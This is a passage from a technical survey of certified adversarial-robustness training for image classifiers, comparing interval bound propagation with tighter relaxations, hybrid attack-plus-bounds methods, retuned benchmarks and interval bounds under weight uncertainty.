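| Bounds | Area | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | FashionMNIST, convolutional | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
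|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0% | 86.8% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0% | 83.7% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | 70.5% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2% | 69.8% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

IBP had the loosest bounds. It also had the best result in every column except the one for a fully connected FashionMNIST network, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1 percent and IBP 40.4. The other methods were far better than no certified training. On a convolutional MNIST network trained on PGD images, the best of the five methods certified only 11.9 percent of the test images at ε = 0.3.

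The hBox result is the hardest to explain, because hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. The best weights for IBP would therefore score at least as well under hBox, so hBox could not score worse than IBP if training always found the best weights. Gradient descent must be finding worse weights with hBox than with IBP.

### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues call a relaxation *continuous* if its output bounds change continuously with the weights. CROWN's relaxation is not continuous because it chooses the lower line for an unstable ReLU by comparing u with −l.

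Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + w), where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is adjustable. Its input lies in [w − 1, w + 1]. If w is slightly below 0, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0, so its lower bound is 0. If w is slightly above 0, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound is w − 1, which is close to −1. In both cases, the true minimum and IBP's lower bound are 0.

Suppose training tries to raise this lower bound, starting from w = 0.1. CROWN's bound is −0.9 and rises with w, so gradient ascent increases w, and the bound doesn't reach 0 until w reaches 1. Lowering w by only 0.1 would also raise the bound to 0, but the gradient at w = 0.1 contains no information about that jump.

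hBox has jumps because it becomes more precise when a neuron becomes stable. Suppose the output subtracts one copy of this neuron from another, so the true output is always 0. Just below w = 1 both copies are unstable, and hBox gives a lower bound close to −2. At w = 1 they become stable, their formulas cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP never cancels the copies, so its bound stays at −2 and has no jump.

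IBP and DeepZ are always continuous. DeepZ's lines have slope u/(u − l), which approaches 1 as l approaches 0 and approaches 0 as u approaches 0, so the lines converge to the exact function as the neuron becomes stable.

### Sensitivity

DeepZ is continuous and much tighter than IBP, but it also trains worse networks. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to *sensitivity*. They shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient, keep the other weights fixed, and write the output bounds as functions of δ. If these functions are ratios of polynomials of degree at most N, the sensitivity is N.

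For IBP, the first layer's bounds are linear in δ. Later layers only scale, add and clip them, so the output bounds are piecewise linear and the sensitivity is 1. The same holds for hBox.

In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of functions of δ. Adding M such ratios with different denominators can multiply the degree by M. In a network with three affine layers and two ReLU layers of M neurons each, the degree can reach 6M², or 60,000 when M is 100. This is only an upper limit, and the coefficients determine how uneven the loss is. But in one example, gradient ascent on DeepZ's bound got stuck at a poor local maximum, although DeepZ was tighter than IBP at every point along the path. Ascent on IBP's bound ended higher.

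In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) offer a related explanation, arguing that certified training depends on the smoothness of the loss as well as the tightness of the bounds. Jovanović and colleagues object that the supporting theory assumes the change in the loss is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. The jumps in hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP violate this assumption.

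### How well these properties predict the results

Of the five methods, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive. hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP are both discontinuous and sensitive. This is consistent with IBP's lead but not with the order of the others, since CROWN-IBP beat DeepZ on every network despite also being discontinuous.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the relaxations, but none of their modified versions beat IBP. For example, always giving CROWN's lower line a slope of 1 removes the jump at u = −l but creates another at u = 0. Using the same line for neurons that are always off removes that jump too, but makes the bounds much looser. Networks trained with either version were worse than those trained with CROWN.

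A more direct experiment added jumps to IBP itself. One version widened every interval by ω at both ends before each ReLU. Another widened each end by an amount that rose gradually from 0 to ω and then jumped back to 0, F times per unit. The second version's bounds are always tighter. With ω = 2 on MNIST, the first version certified 73.4 percent of images. The second certified 78.3 percent at F = 1, 68.0 percent at F = 100, and 11.3 percent at F = 1,000, which is about the score for guessing.

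A few jumps were therefore worth accepting for tighter bounds, but many ruined training. Raising F also makes the bound steeper between jumps, where its slope is 1 + ωF. At ω = 2 and F = 100, the slope contributes a factor of 201 at every ReLU layer, so exploding gradients may have caused some of the damage.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and unevenness are the problem, removing them should let tight relaxations win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights,

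L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + e)],

where each entry of e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They proved that this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable unless the original loss grows extremely fast. It also makes local minima shallower.

For the neuron ReLU(x + w), smoothing CROWN's lower bound with σ = 0.1 changes its slope at w = 0.1 from 1 to about −1.6, so gradient ascent lowers w, towards the better side of the jump. But too much smoothing also removes useful detail. On one small network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

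Computing the average exactly is impractical, so Balauca and colleagues used two estimators. *Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration* (PGPE) evaluates the loss at pairs of points θ + e and θ − e, multiplies each pair's difference in loss by e, and adds the results. It needs no gradients, so it also works with non-differentiable bounds. *Randomized gradient smoothing* (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at a few perturbed points, which takes far less computation.

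PGPE and RGS can disagree near a jump. At w = 0.1 with noise of 0.2, PGPE compares CROWN's bounds, which are −0.7 at w = 0.3 and 0 at w = −0.1. It estimates a slope of −0.7/0.4 = −1.75, which has the correct sign. RGS averages the slopes at those points, 1 and 0, and gets 0.5, which still moves w the wrong way. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not generally recover the smoothed gradient when the loss has jumps.

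### Whether tight relaxations then win

Balauca and colleagues first used PGPE on small three-layer networks. They used DeepPoly, which gives the same bounds as CROWN, and checked all networks with MN-BAB, a complete verifier. The table shows certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
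| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

When both were trained with PGPE, CROWN beat IBP in all four settings, partly because PGPE made IBP 3 to 4 points worse. CROWN with PGPE did better than ordinary IBP training at the two small radii and worse at the two large ones. PGPE is a weak optimiser for networks of this size because its 256 loss evaluations per step cover at most 128 directions, while the networks had more than 5,000 weights.

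RGS made it possible to train a larger, five-layer network. The last column shows runs that started from IBP-trained weights, and a dash means Balauca and colleagues report no result.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN | CROWN, RGS | CROWN, RGS after IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | 97.15% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71% | – | 87.04% | 88.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% | – |
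| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | – | 25.25% | 29.25% |

At small radii, tight bounds now clearly outperform loose ones, but smoothing does not account for most of the gain on CIFAR-10. CROWN already beat IBP by 7.8 points with ordinary gradients, and RGS added only 1.75, so the paradox had largely disappeared at this radius before any smoothing. In earlier results at 2/255, CAP and CROWN-IBP also did better than plain IBP. Jovanović and colleagues ran their comparison only at large radii.

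The RGS results also make it hard to tell how much the jumps matter. On the three-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, RGS reached 41.14 percent and PGPE 38.95, even though RGS's gradients don't account for the jumps. On a much smaller MNIST network with 1,100 weights, where PGPE can explore a larger share of the directions, PGPE reached 85.00 percent and RGS 82.66.

Training with RGS takes about twice as long as ordinary CROWN training, which is already slow. For the five-layer network, the published times per epoch imply about 70 GPU-hours on MNIST and 350 on CIFAR-10. IBP training took ten minutes on MNIST and one hour on CIFAR-10. PGPE would have needed an estimated 40 GPU-hours per epoch on MNIST, so Balauca and colleagues did not train this network with it.

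CROWN was also too slow for the larger CNN7. CNN7 trained with IBP reached 55.99 percent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, slightly more than the five-layer network trained with CROWN and RGS. A wider five-layer network trained with RGS reached 59.34 percent with less than a tenth of CNN7's weights.

### IBP training raises tightness

The second explanation, which Mao and colleagues argue for, is that IBP training raises the network's tightness τ, the ratio of the optimal box's width to the IBP box's width. A randomly initialised network has a very low τ.

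In the running example with an adjustable weight w on x₂, IBP training lowered w while the true range stayed at [0, 2]. IBP's range is [0, 2 + 2w], so τ is 1/(1 + w), which rises from 0.5 at w = 1 to 0.67 at w = 0.5.

Mao and colleagues prove a more general result for deep linear networks. Let W* = |W_L⋯W₁| and W† = |W_L|⋯|W₁| be the matrices that give the optimal and IBP radii. The theorem assumes that no input coordinate exceeds 1 in size and that every entry of W* is the same fraction τ of the matching entry of W†. It also assumes that

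‖∇W*ᵢⱼ‖/W*ᵢⱼ ≤ c · ‖∇W†ᵢⱼ‖/W†ᵢⱼ,

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. The constant c has to be small, and 1/(1 + 4M) is small enough if M is the largest row sum of W*. The published statement has W*ᵢⱼ in the last denominator, but the proof uses W†ᵢⱼ.

Let R(ε) be the average certified loss, so that R(ε) − R(0) is the part caused by the width of the boxes. Under these assumptions, a small gradient step that reduces this part cannot lower τ, to first order. The theorem does not cover steps that reduce the ordinary loss R(0), which could raise or lower τ.

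The condition on the gradients requires the optimal radius to change much less with the weights, in relative terms, than the IBP radius. A two-layer fully connected network can never meet this condition. Changing one weight changes the sum of the path weights and the sum of their absolute values at the same rate, apart from the sign, so the two gradients have the same length. Since W*ᵢⱼ is never larger than W†ᵢⱼ, the relative change of W*ᵢⱼ is at least as large. Some deeper networks do meet the condition, but the main evidence is experimental.

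### Tightness after training

Mao and colleagues measured local tightness on CIFAR-10 for a four-layer convolutional network trained in five ways. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates a smaller box placed inside the full one. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | τ at 2/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | τ at 8/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
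|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At radius 2/255, IBP's boxes are about 1,000 times too wide on the PGD-trained network but only 1.25 times too wide on the IBP-trained one. At both radii, standard accuracy falls as τ rises.

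High tightness restricts a network because the paths from an input to an output must mostly have the same sign. If a share s of the total absolute path weight has the minority sign, it cancels an equal share of the rest, which leaves a tightness of τ = 1 − 2s. For the PGD-trained network at 2/255, s is about 49.95 percent, so positive and negative paths almost balance. For the IBP-trained networks, s is about 10 percent at 2/255 and 1 percent at 8/255.

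Exact bounds are even more restrictive because they determine most of the signs in the merged matrix of a two-layer linear network without zero weights. A different sign pattern requires weakening or removing some of the network's paths, as happens in the running example when w shrinks.

Whether this sacrifice improves certified accuracy depends on the radius. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP, τ rose with the radius to 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it. Up to ε = 0.005, the restrictions needed for high tightness reduced both standard and certified accuracy. From ε = 0.01 upwards, certified accuracy was higher because the networks became much easier to verify.

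### Width and depth

If tightness limits what a network can learn, widening its layers should help more than adding new ones. Before training, tightness τ falls much faster with depth than with width, so added layers need much more correction than added width.

Mao and colleagues used IBP to train networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They measured how well each network could fit the data under these restrictions by counting the training images IBP could certify. The fit peaked at seven layers and then declined, even though more layers should improve it. Over the same range, τ fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose, which suggests that keeping the bounds narrow took up more of the deeper networks' capacity.

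Widening CNN7 from 0.5 to 16 times its usual width, by contrast, steadily improved the fit, though by less each time, and gradually lowered τ. On a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers at ε = 0.1, widening the layers from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.71 to 79.89 percent and lowered τ from 0.871 to 0.803.

The gains on CNN7's test images were smaller. Doubling its width at 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 55.85 to 56.18 percent with IBP and from 60.87 to 62.03 percent with IBP-R. The paper states that width helped in every setting, but at 8/255 the wider IBP-trained network had a certified accuracy of 33.98 percent, compared with 34.17 percent for the standard one.

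### How the explanations fit together

The first table ranks the bounds by their precision on a conventionally trained network. IBP training changes the network until IBP's bounds are nearly exact, so a tighter method has little left to improve. The ranking can even reverse, as it did when CROWN certified far fewer images than IBP on IBP-trained networks. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, 2021) proves that CROWN with suitable lines is always tighter than IBP, so those failures came from its choice of lines.

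IBP's loss is continuous and has low sensitivity, which helps explain how gradient descent gets to such a network. The loss also penalises wide intervals at every layer. A tighter relaxation puts less pressure on the network to become simpler. This helps at small radii, where networks can be certified without much simplification, but hurts at large ones.

Smoothing the loss did not remove that disadvantage. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN with RGS certified 25.25 percent of images, while ordinary IBP certified 29.12 percent. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large boxes make many more neurons unstable, so the network needs stronger restrictions than CROWN's loss imposes. They did not test this, and they say it is unknown whether jumps, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox. When training started from IBP-trained weights, CROWN with RGS certified 29.25 percent, so tight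 bounds could improve a network that IBP had already simplified, but only slightly.

Neither explanation predicts how much tightness a given radius requires. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had a tightness τ of 0.033 at radius 2/255 and 0.950 at radius 8/255.

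## Combining interval bounds with adversarial attacks in training

The best level of tightness varies with the radius, so newer training methods make it possible to adjust how strongly training favors tight bounds. They combine the IBP loss, which is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, with the loss on an image that PGD finds, which is a lower bound.

### Why the training loss need not be sound

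The combined loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value no longer proves that the network is robust. The final guarantee still holds because it comes from running a sound verifier on the trained network. Training with the combined loss only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify.

Training with a sound loss can also damage a network unnecessarily. In the running example with an adjustable weight w on x₂ and a margin of 3 − y, the network is already robust at w = 1. IBP's bounds are too loose to prove this, so IBP training shrinks w and gradually removes x₂ from the computation. CROWN, applied separately to four squares, proves a margin of at least 0.5 without changing w.

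*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on ImageNet. The best accuracy under attack was 57.70 percent at ε = 4/255. The best certified accuracy was 9.54 percent at ε = 1/255, on smaller versions of the images.

### One control from attacks to intervals

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses *expressive* if a single number α moves it continuously upwards from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1. Let m hold the margins on the image that the attack finds, let q hold IBP's lower bounds on the margins, and let ℓ be the cross-entropy as a function of the margins. Their simplest method, MTL-IBP, averages the two losses:

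(1 − α) · ℓ(m) + α · ℓ(q).

The name refers to multi-task learning, with the two tasks being resistance to attacks and tight bounds. CC-IBP, for "convex combination", averages the margins, then computes the loss ℓ((1 − α)m + αq). Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses.

In the running example with w = 1, the attack finds a margin of 1 and IBP gives −1. The table shows the resulting losses.

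| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| CC-IBP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.31 |

The value of α also affects how strongly training pushes w towards zero. With pure IBP, the gradient with respect to w is 1.46. At α = 0.1 it is 0.15 for MTL-IBP and 0.06 for CC-IBP, and at α = 0 it is zero. The same α therefore has different effects in different methods, so it needs to be tuned separately for each.

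### Small boxes around an attack

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), which shrinks the input box instead of averaging two results. SABR first runs PGD in the full box. It then places a box of radius λε around the point PGD found, moving the centre just far enough inwards for the small box to fit inside the full one. IBP propagates only this small box through the network.

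Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, and PGD raises it to 0.6. The small box has radius λε = 0.02, so SABR moves its centre to 0.58 and propagates the interval [0.56, 0.60]. SABR is ordinary IBP training at λ = 1, where the small box is the same as the full box, and becomes adversarial training as λ approaches 0.

In the running example, SABR bounds the margin by 1 − 2λ, the same bound CC-IBP gives with α = λ. The two no longer match in deeper networks, because the output box doesn't shrink in proportion to the input box. Müller and colleagues proved that the average radius after a ReLU grows faster than the radius before it if negative interval centres are more common than positive ones of the same size. They found more inactive than active ReLUs in trained networks, which suggests such an imbalance.

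For example, suppose three neurons have intervals with centres −1, −1 and 1. With radius 1, ReLU leaves radii of 0, 0 and 1. With radius 2, it leaves 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Doubling the input radius multiplies the average output radius by 2.5, so halving it cuts the output width by more than half. This is why training with a small box can constrain the weights much less than training with the full box.

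The small box may miss the worst input, since PGD may have searched in the wrong place, and SABR's loss is then too low. The loss can also be too high, because IBP still overestimates the range of outputs for the small box.

### Attacks inside the network

TAPS divides the network instead of the input box. Melis and colleagues describe it as using IBP for the first part and adversarial training for the second. IBP produces a box of hidden activations, and PGD searches this box for the point that gives the worst output. The box may contain activations that no image produces, which makes the loss too high, while PGD may miss the worst point, which makes the loss too low. These errors partly cancel. TAPS becomes more like adversarial training as the split moves towards the input, and more like IBP as it moves towards the output. STAPS uses the same method but starts from SABR's small box.

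IBP-R is the closest to adversarial training. It trains on attacks over a region larger than the one to be certified, and uses interval bounds only in a penalty on the area of the verifier's ReLU relaxations. Like RS loss, this penalty makes the network easier to verify without directly bounding its worst-case loss.

De Palma and colleagues found that a closer approximation to the worst-case loss did not necessarily give a better network. They argue that being able to tune the balance matters more than the exact formula. Later tests by Kaulen and colleagues support this for the three averaging methods, which performed similarly on CIFAR-10, although Exp-IBP was slightly worse at ε = 2/255.

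### What the attack and the verifier cost

Melis and colleagues estimate that a training step takes 2T with IBP and (M + 2)T with SABR or MTL-IBP, where T is the time for an ordinary training step and M is the number of attack steps. With eight attack steps, SABR and MTL-IBP take five times as long as IBP. TAPS runs a separate attack for each class. For ten classes, eight steps and half of the computation after the split, their formula gives 46T.

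Verification also takes more computation, because fast bounds are no longer enough. For the MTL-IBP network that De Palma and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy was 51.35 percent with incomplete verification and 63.24 percent with complete verification. At ε = 8/255 the figures were 34.64 and 35.44 percent, so the fast bounds lost little.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

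Researchers had usually tuned each method by hand and reported one network per benchmark. CTBench, a library and benchmark that Mao, Balauca and Vechev released in 2025, implemented the methods in a shared codebase and tuned each by grid search, with up to 250 evaluations. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this showed that systematic tuning improves the guarantees. But CTBench tuned each method for a single trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, which often favoured certified accuracy.

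Kaulen and colleagues compare *Pareto fronts* instead. A network belongs to a method's front if none of the method's other networks is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. To find the fronts, they ran three searches of 100 training runs for each method on each benchmark. Each search began with ten random settings, then repeatedly tried the setting predicted, from earlier results, to extend the front most. It could vary the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the training radius, the strength of the attack and each method's own controls.

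Running a complete verifier after each of the 300 runs would have taken too long, so the searches used IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN to estimate certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues then checked the networks on the fronts with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image and skipping near-duplicates. The fast estimates sometimes predicted the final results poorly. For MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.33, so the search may have missed better settings.

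The next table shows CTBench's results beside those of comparable networks from the new fronts. Each pair gives the standard and then the certified accuracy of the seven-layer CNN7, in percent.

| Dataset and ε | Method | CTBench | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
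| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

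Several methods had been badly undertuned. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points of standard accuracy and 4 points of certified accuracy at ε = 2/255. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR gained more than 11 points of standard accuracy and 6 points of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in the two older methods to restoring the ordinary loss, which Shi and colleagues had dropped. The IBP settings Kaulen and colleagues list all keep some weight on this loss until the end of training.

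Attacks still clearly help at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the retuned SABR and MTL-IBP networks have certified accuracy about 8.5 points higher than IBP, and much higher standard accuracy. SABR does best when standard accuracy matters most, with 83.10 percent standard and 60.03 percent certified accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 64.61 percent, but another SABR network comes within 0.12 points of it. This difference means little because repeated training runs had standard deviations of up to 0.5 points.

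### The stall at the larger radius

At ε = 8/255, the highest certified accuracy on each front was 35.74 percent for MTL-IBP, 35.35 for IBP, 34.96 for SABR and 34.78 for CROWN-IBP. Shi and colleagues reached 34.97 percent with improved IBP in 2021. Five years of new methods raised certified accuracy by less than a percentage point and standard accuracy by somewhat more. Where standard accuracy has priority, the two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, give the best trade-offs. One IBP network has a standard accuracy of 62.20 percent and a certified accuracy of 28.33 percent.

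The tuned values of α and λ may explain why the methods converge. At 2/255, the listed MTL-IBP networks use α of 0.001 or 0.002, and the SABR networks use λ between 0.012 and 0.029. At 8/255, the networks with the highest certified accuracy use α = 0.488 and λ = 0.5, and 0.5 was the largest value the search allowed. Training for a large radius seems to require tightening the bounds so much that the newer methods move back towards plain IBP.

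On MNIST at ε = 0.3, plain IBP certified 94.00 percent of the test images after retuning, slightly more than MTL-IBP (93.73 percent) and SABR (93.55 percent).

### Tuning on the test set

To keep their results comparable, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is usual in the field, although they call this clearly problematic. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a random fifth of the training set held out for validation and used the test set only for the final evaluation.

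At ε = 2/255, every new front was strictly worse than the one tuned on test images, and at 8/255 this was almost always true. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise. They plot the difference but give no average. Part of the drop could come from training on fewer images, if the validation images did not go back into the training set.

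Fair comparisons also take a lot of computation. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the search took 237 hours on one GPU and the final verification another 1,315. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced verification to about 208 hours and left the front almost unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of extending time limits to certify a few more images.

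### Learning from a robust teacher

Melis and colleagues keep the IBP loss but change what the network learns from the attack. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a *teacher* network on PGD images and then freezes it. A *student* with the same architecture learns from the loss

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α · IBP loss.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the original. The attack targets the student, and the interval bounds don't involve the teacher.

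In ordinary adversarial training, a larger margin always lowers the loss, which approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target instead. If the teacher gives one class 0.9 and another 0.1, the best margin between them is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the objective smoother. The attack term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the strict definition of an expressive loss.

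The student is less accurate than the teacher but easier to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher's standard accuracy was 73.55 percent, and it withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on 41.99 percent of images. But α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student's standard accuracy was 53.69 percent, and it withstood AutoAttack on 36.69 percent of images. The verifier certified 35.84 percent, so very few images remained undecided.

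| Dataset and ε | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified, MTL-IBP in CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 27.73% |

Melis and colleagues describe these results as the state of the art for ReLU networks, but their baselines come mostly from CTBench. Against the retuned networks, AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy shrinks to about 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.1 at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP is ahead by 2.5 points, with nearly the same standard accuracy. Melis and colleagues did little tuning, so a full hyperparameter search might improve AD-CERT too.

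Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, another method from 2026, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features. When both methods used the same code, teacher, settings and verifier, CC-DIST's standard accuracy was 1.7 points higher on average, but its certified accuracy was 3.5 points lower. CC-DIST's originally published results are closer to AD-CERT's, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

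Among the ReLU networks in the main comparison by Melis and colleagues and the retuned CNN7 networks of Kaulen and colleagues, the highest certified accuracies on MNIST are 98.53 percent at 0.1 (AD-CERT) and 94.00 percent at 0.3 (IBP). On CIFAR-10 they are 65.08 percent at 2/255 and 35.84 percent at 8/255, both from AD-CERT, and on Tiny ImageNet the highest is 30.67 percent (MTL-IBP). SortNet, a different kind of network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, certifies 40.39 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest overall, with a standard accuracy of 54.84 percent. At 2/255 it certifies only 56.94 percent.

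### Whether the certificates improve security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate shows that the predicted class stays the same near an input. It doesn't show that the class is correct or that the input is untampered, since an image an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. Their example is a constant classifier, which has a certificate for every input.

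People may also misunderstand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certified may neglect other defences, although the usual certificates don't cover rotations, model theft or backdoors planted during training. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting access to the certificates.

Certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly, so a constant classifier would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The constant classifier therefore doesn't undermine certified accuracy as a benchmark, but Cullen and colleagues' objection does apply to a deployed system, where nobody knows the correct class.

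Suppose a system receives an image x′ and proves that the network gives every image within ε of it the same class. If an attacker produced x′ by changing each pixel of an original image by at most ε, the original is within the certified range, so the attack did not change the prediction, although the prediction may have been wrong from the start. If an attack did change the prediction and x′ still has such a certificate, the attacker must have changed at least one pixel by more than ε. Cullen and colleagues accept that the class stays constant when the attacker respects the bound.

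The dispute is then about whether anything enforces that bound. An attacker who controls an image file can change a pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255, or rotate the picture. The assumption is easier to defend when the box describes something physical, such as the known error of a sensor. Checking each input as it arrives also requires a fast verifier. IBP is fast enough, but networks trained with a small α often need a complete verifier, which took an average of 47 seconds per image for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255.

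## Interval bounds when the weights vary

The certificates so far assume that the deployed network has exactly the same weights as the verified network. But compression rounds the weights, further training changes them, and an attacker can tamper with them through hardware faults. Uncertain training data also leads to a range of possible weights. If each weight lies in a known interval, IBP can use the weight intervals together with the activation intervals to compute bounds that hold for every network whose weights lie in those intervals.

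### Multiplying two intervals

When both the weights and the inputs vary, each term in a neuron's sum is a product of two intervals, which ranges from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. For a weight in [0.9, 1.1] and an input in [−1, 2], those products are −0.9, 1.8, −1.1 and 2.2, so the exact range is [−1.1, 2.2]. The lower end of the neuron's interval is the sum of the smallest products from each term and the lower end of the bias, and the upper end is the sum of the largest products and the upper end of the bias. This interval is exact for a single neuron in a fully connected layer, because each weight and each input appears only once in the sum.

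This rule needs a minimum and a maximum for every weight before the sum, which ordinary matrix multiplication cannot provide. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use a faster rule that they credit to the mathematician Siegfried Rump. Let the weights have centres A and radii R, and the inputs centres B and radii s. If a weight is A + a and an input is B + b, their product is

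AB + Ab + aB + ab.

The last three terms have sizes of at most |A|s, R|B| and Rs. For a whole layer, leaving out the biases, this gives

new centre = AB, new radius = |A|s + R(|B| + s),

which takes three matrix products. In the example, A = 1, R = 0.1, B = 0.5 and s = 1.5, so the centre is 0.5 and the radius is 1.5 + 0.1 · 2 = 1.7. The result is [−1.2, 2.2].

The lower end is 0.1 too low because the rule allows for all three error terms being negative at once. Here Ab and aB are both negative only if a and b are both negative, which makes ab positive. In general, the error is twice the smallest of |A|s, R|B| and Rs, and it occurs at only one end. The faster interval's width is twice the sum of these three terms, so the error is at most a third of that width, and the faster interval is at most 1.5 times as wide as the exact one. The product [0, 2] · [0, 2] reaches this limit, since its exact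 range is [0, 4] and the faster rule gives [−2, 4].

### One weight in many places

A convolution uses the same weights at every position in an image, and a recurrent network does so at every time step. Interval arithmetic treats each use as a separate weight, which creates a new dependency problem. Suppose a convolution multiplies two pixels, both equal to 1, by a weight w in [0.9, 1.1], and the next layer subtracts one result from the other. The difference is always 0, but IBP gives [−0.2, 0.2].

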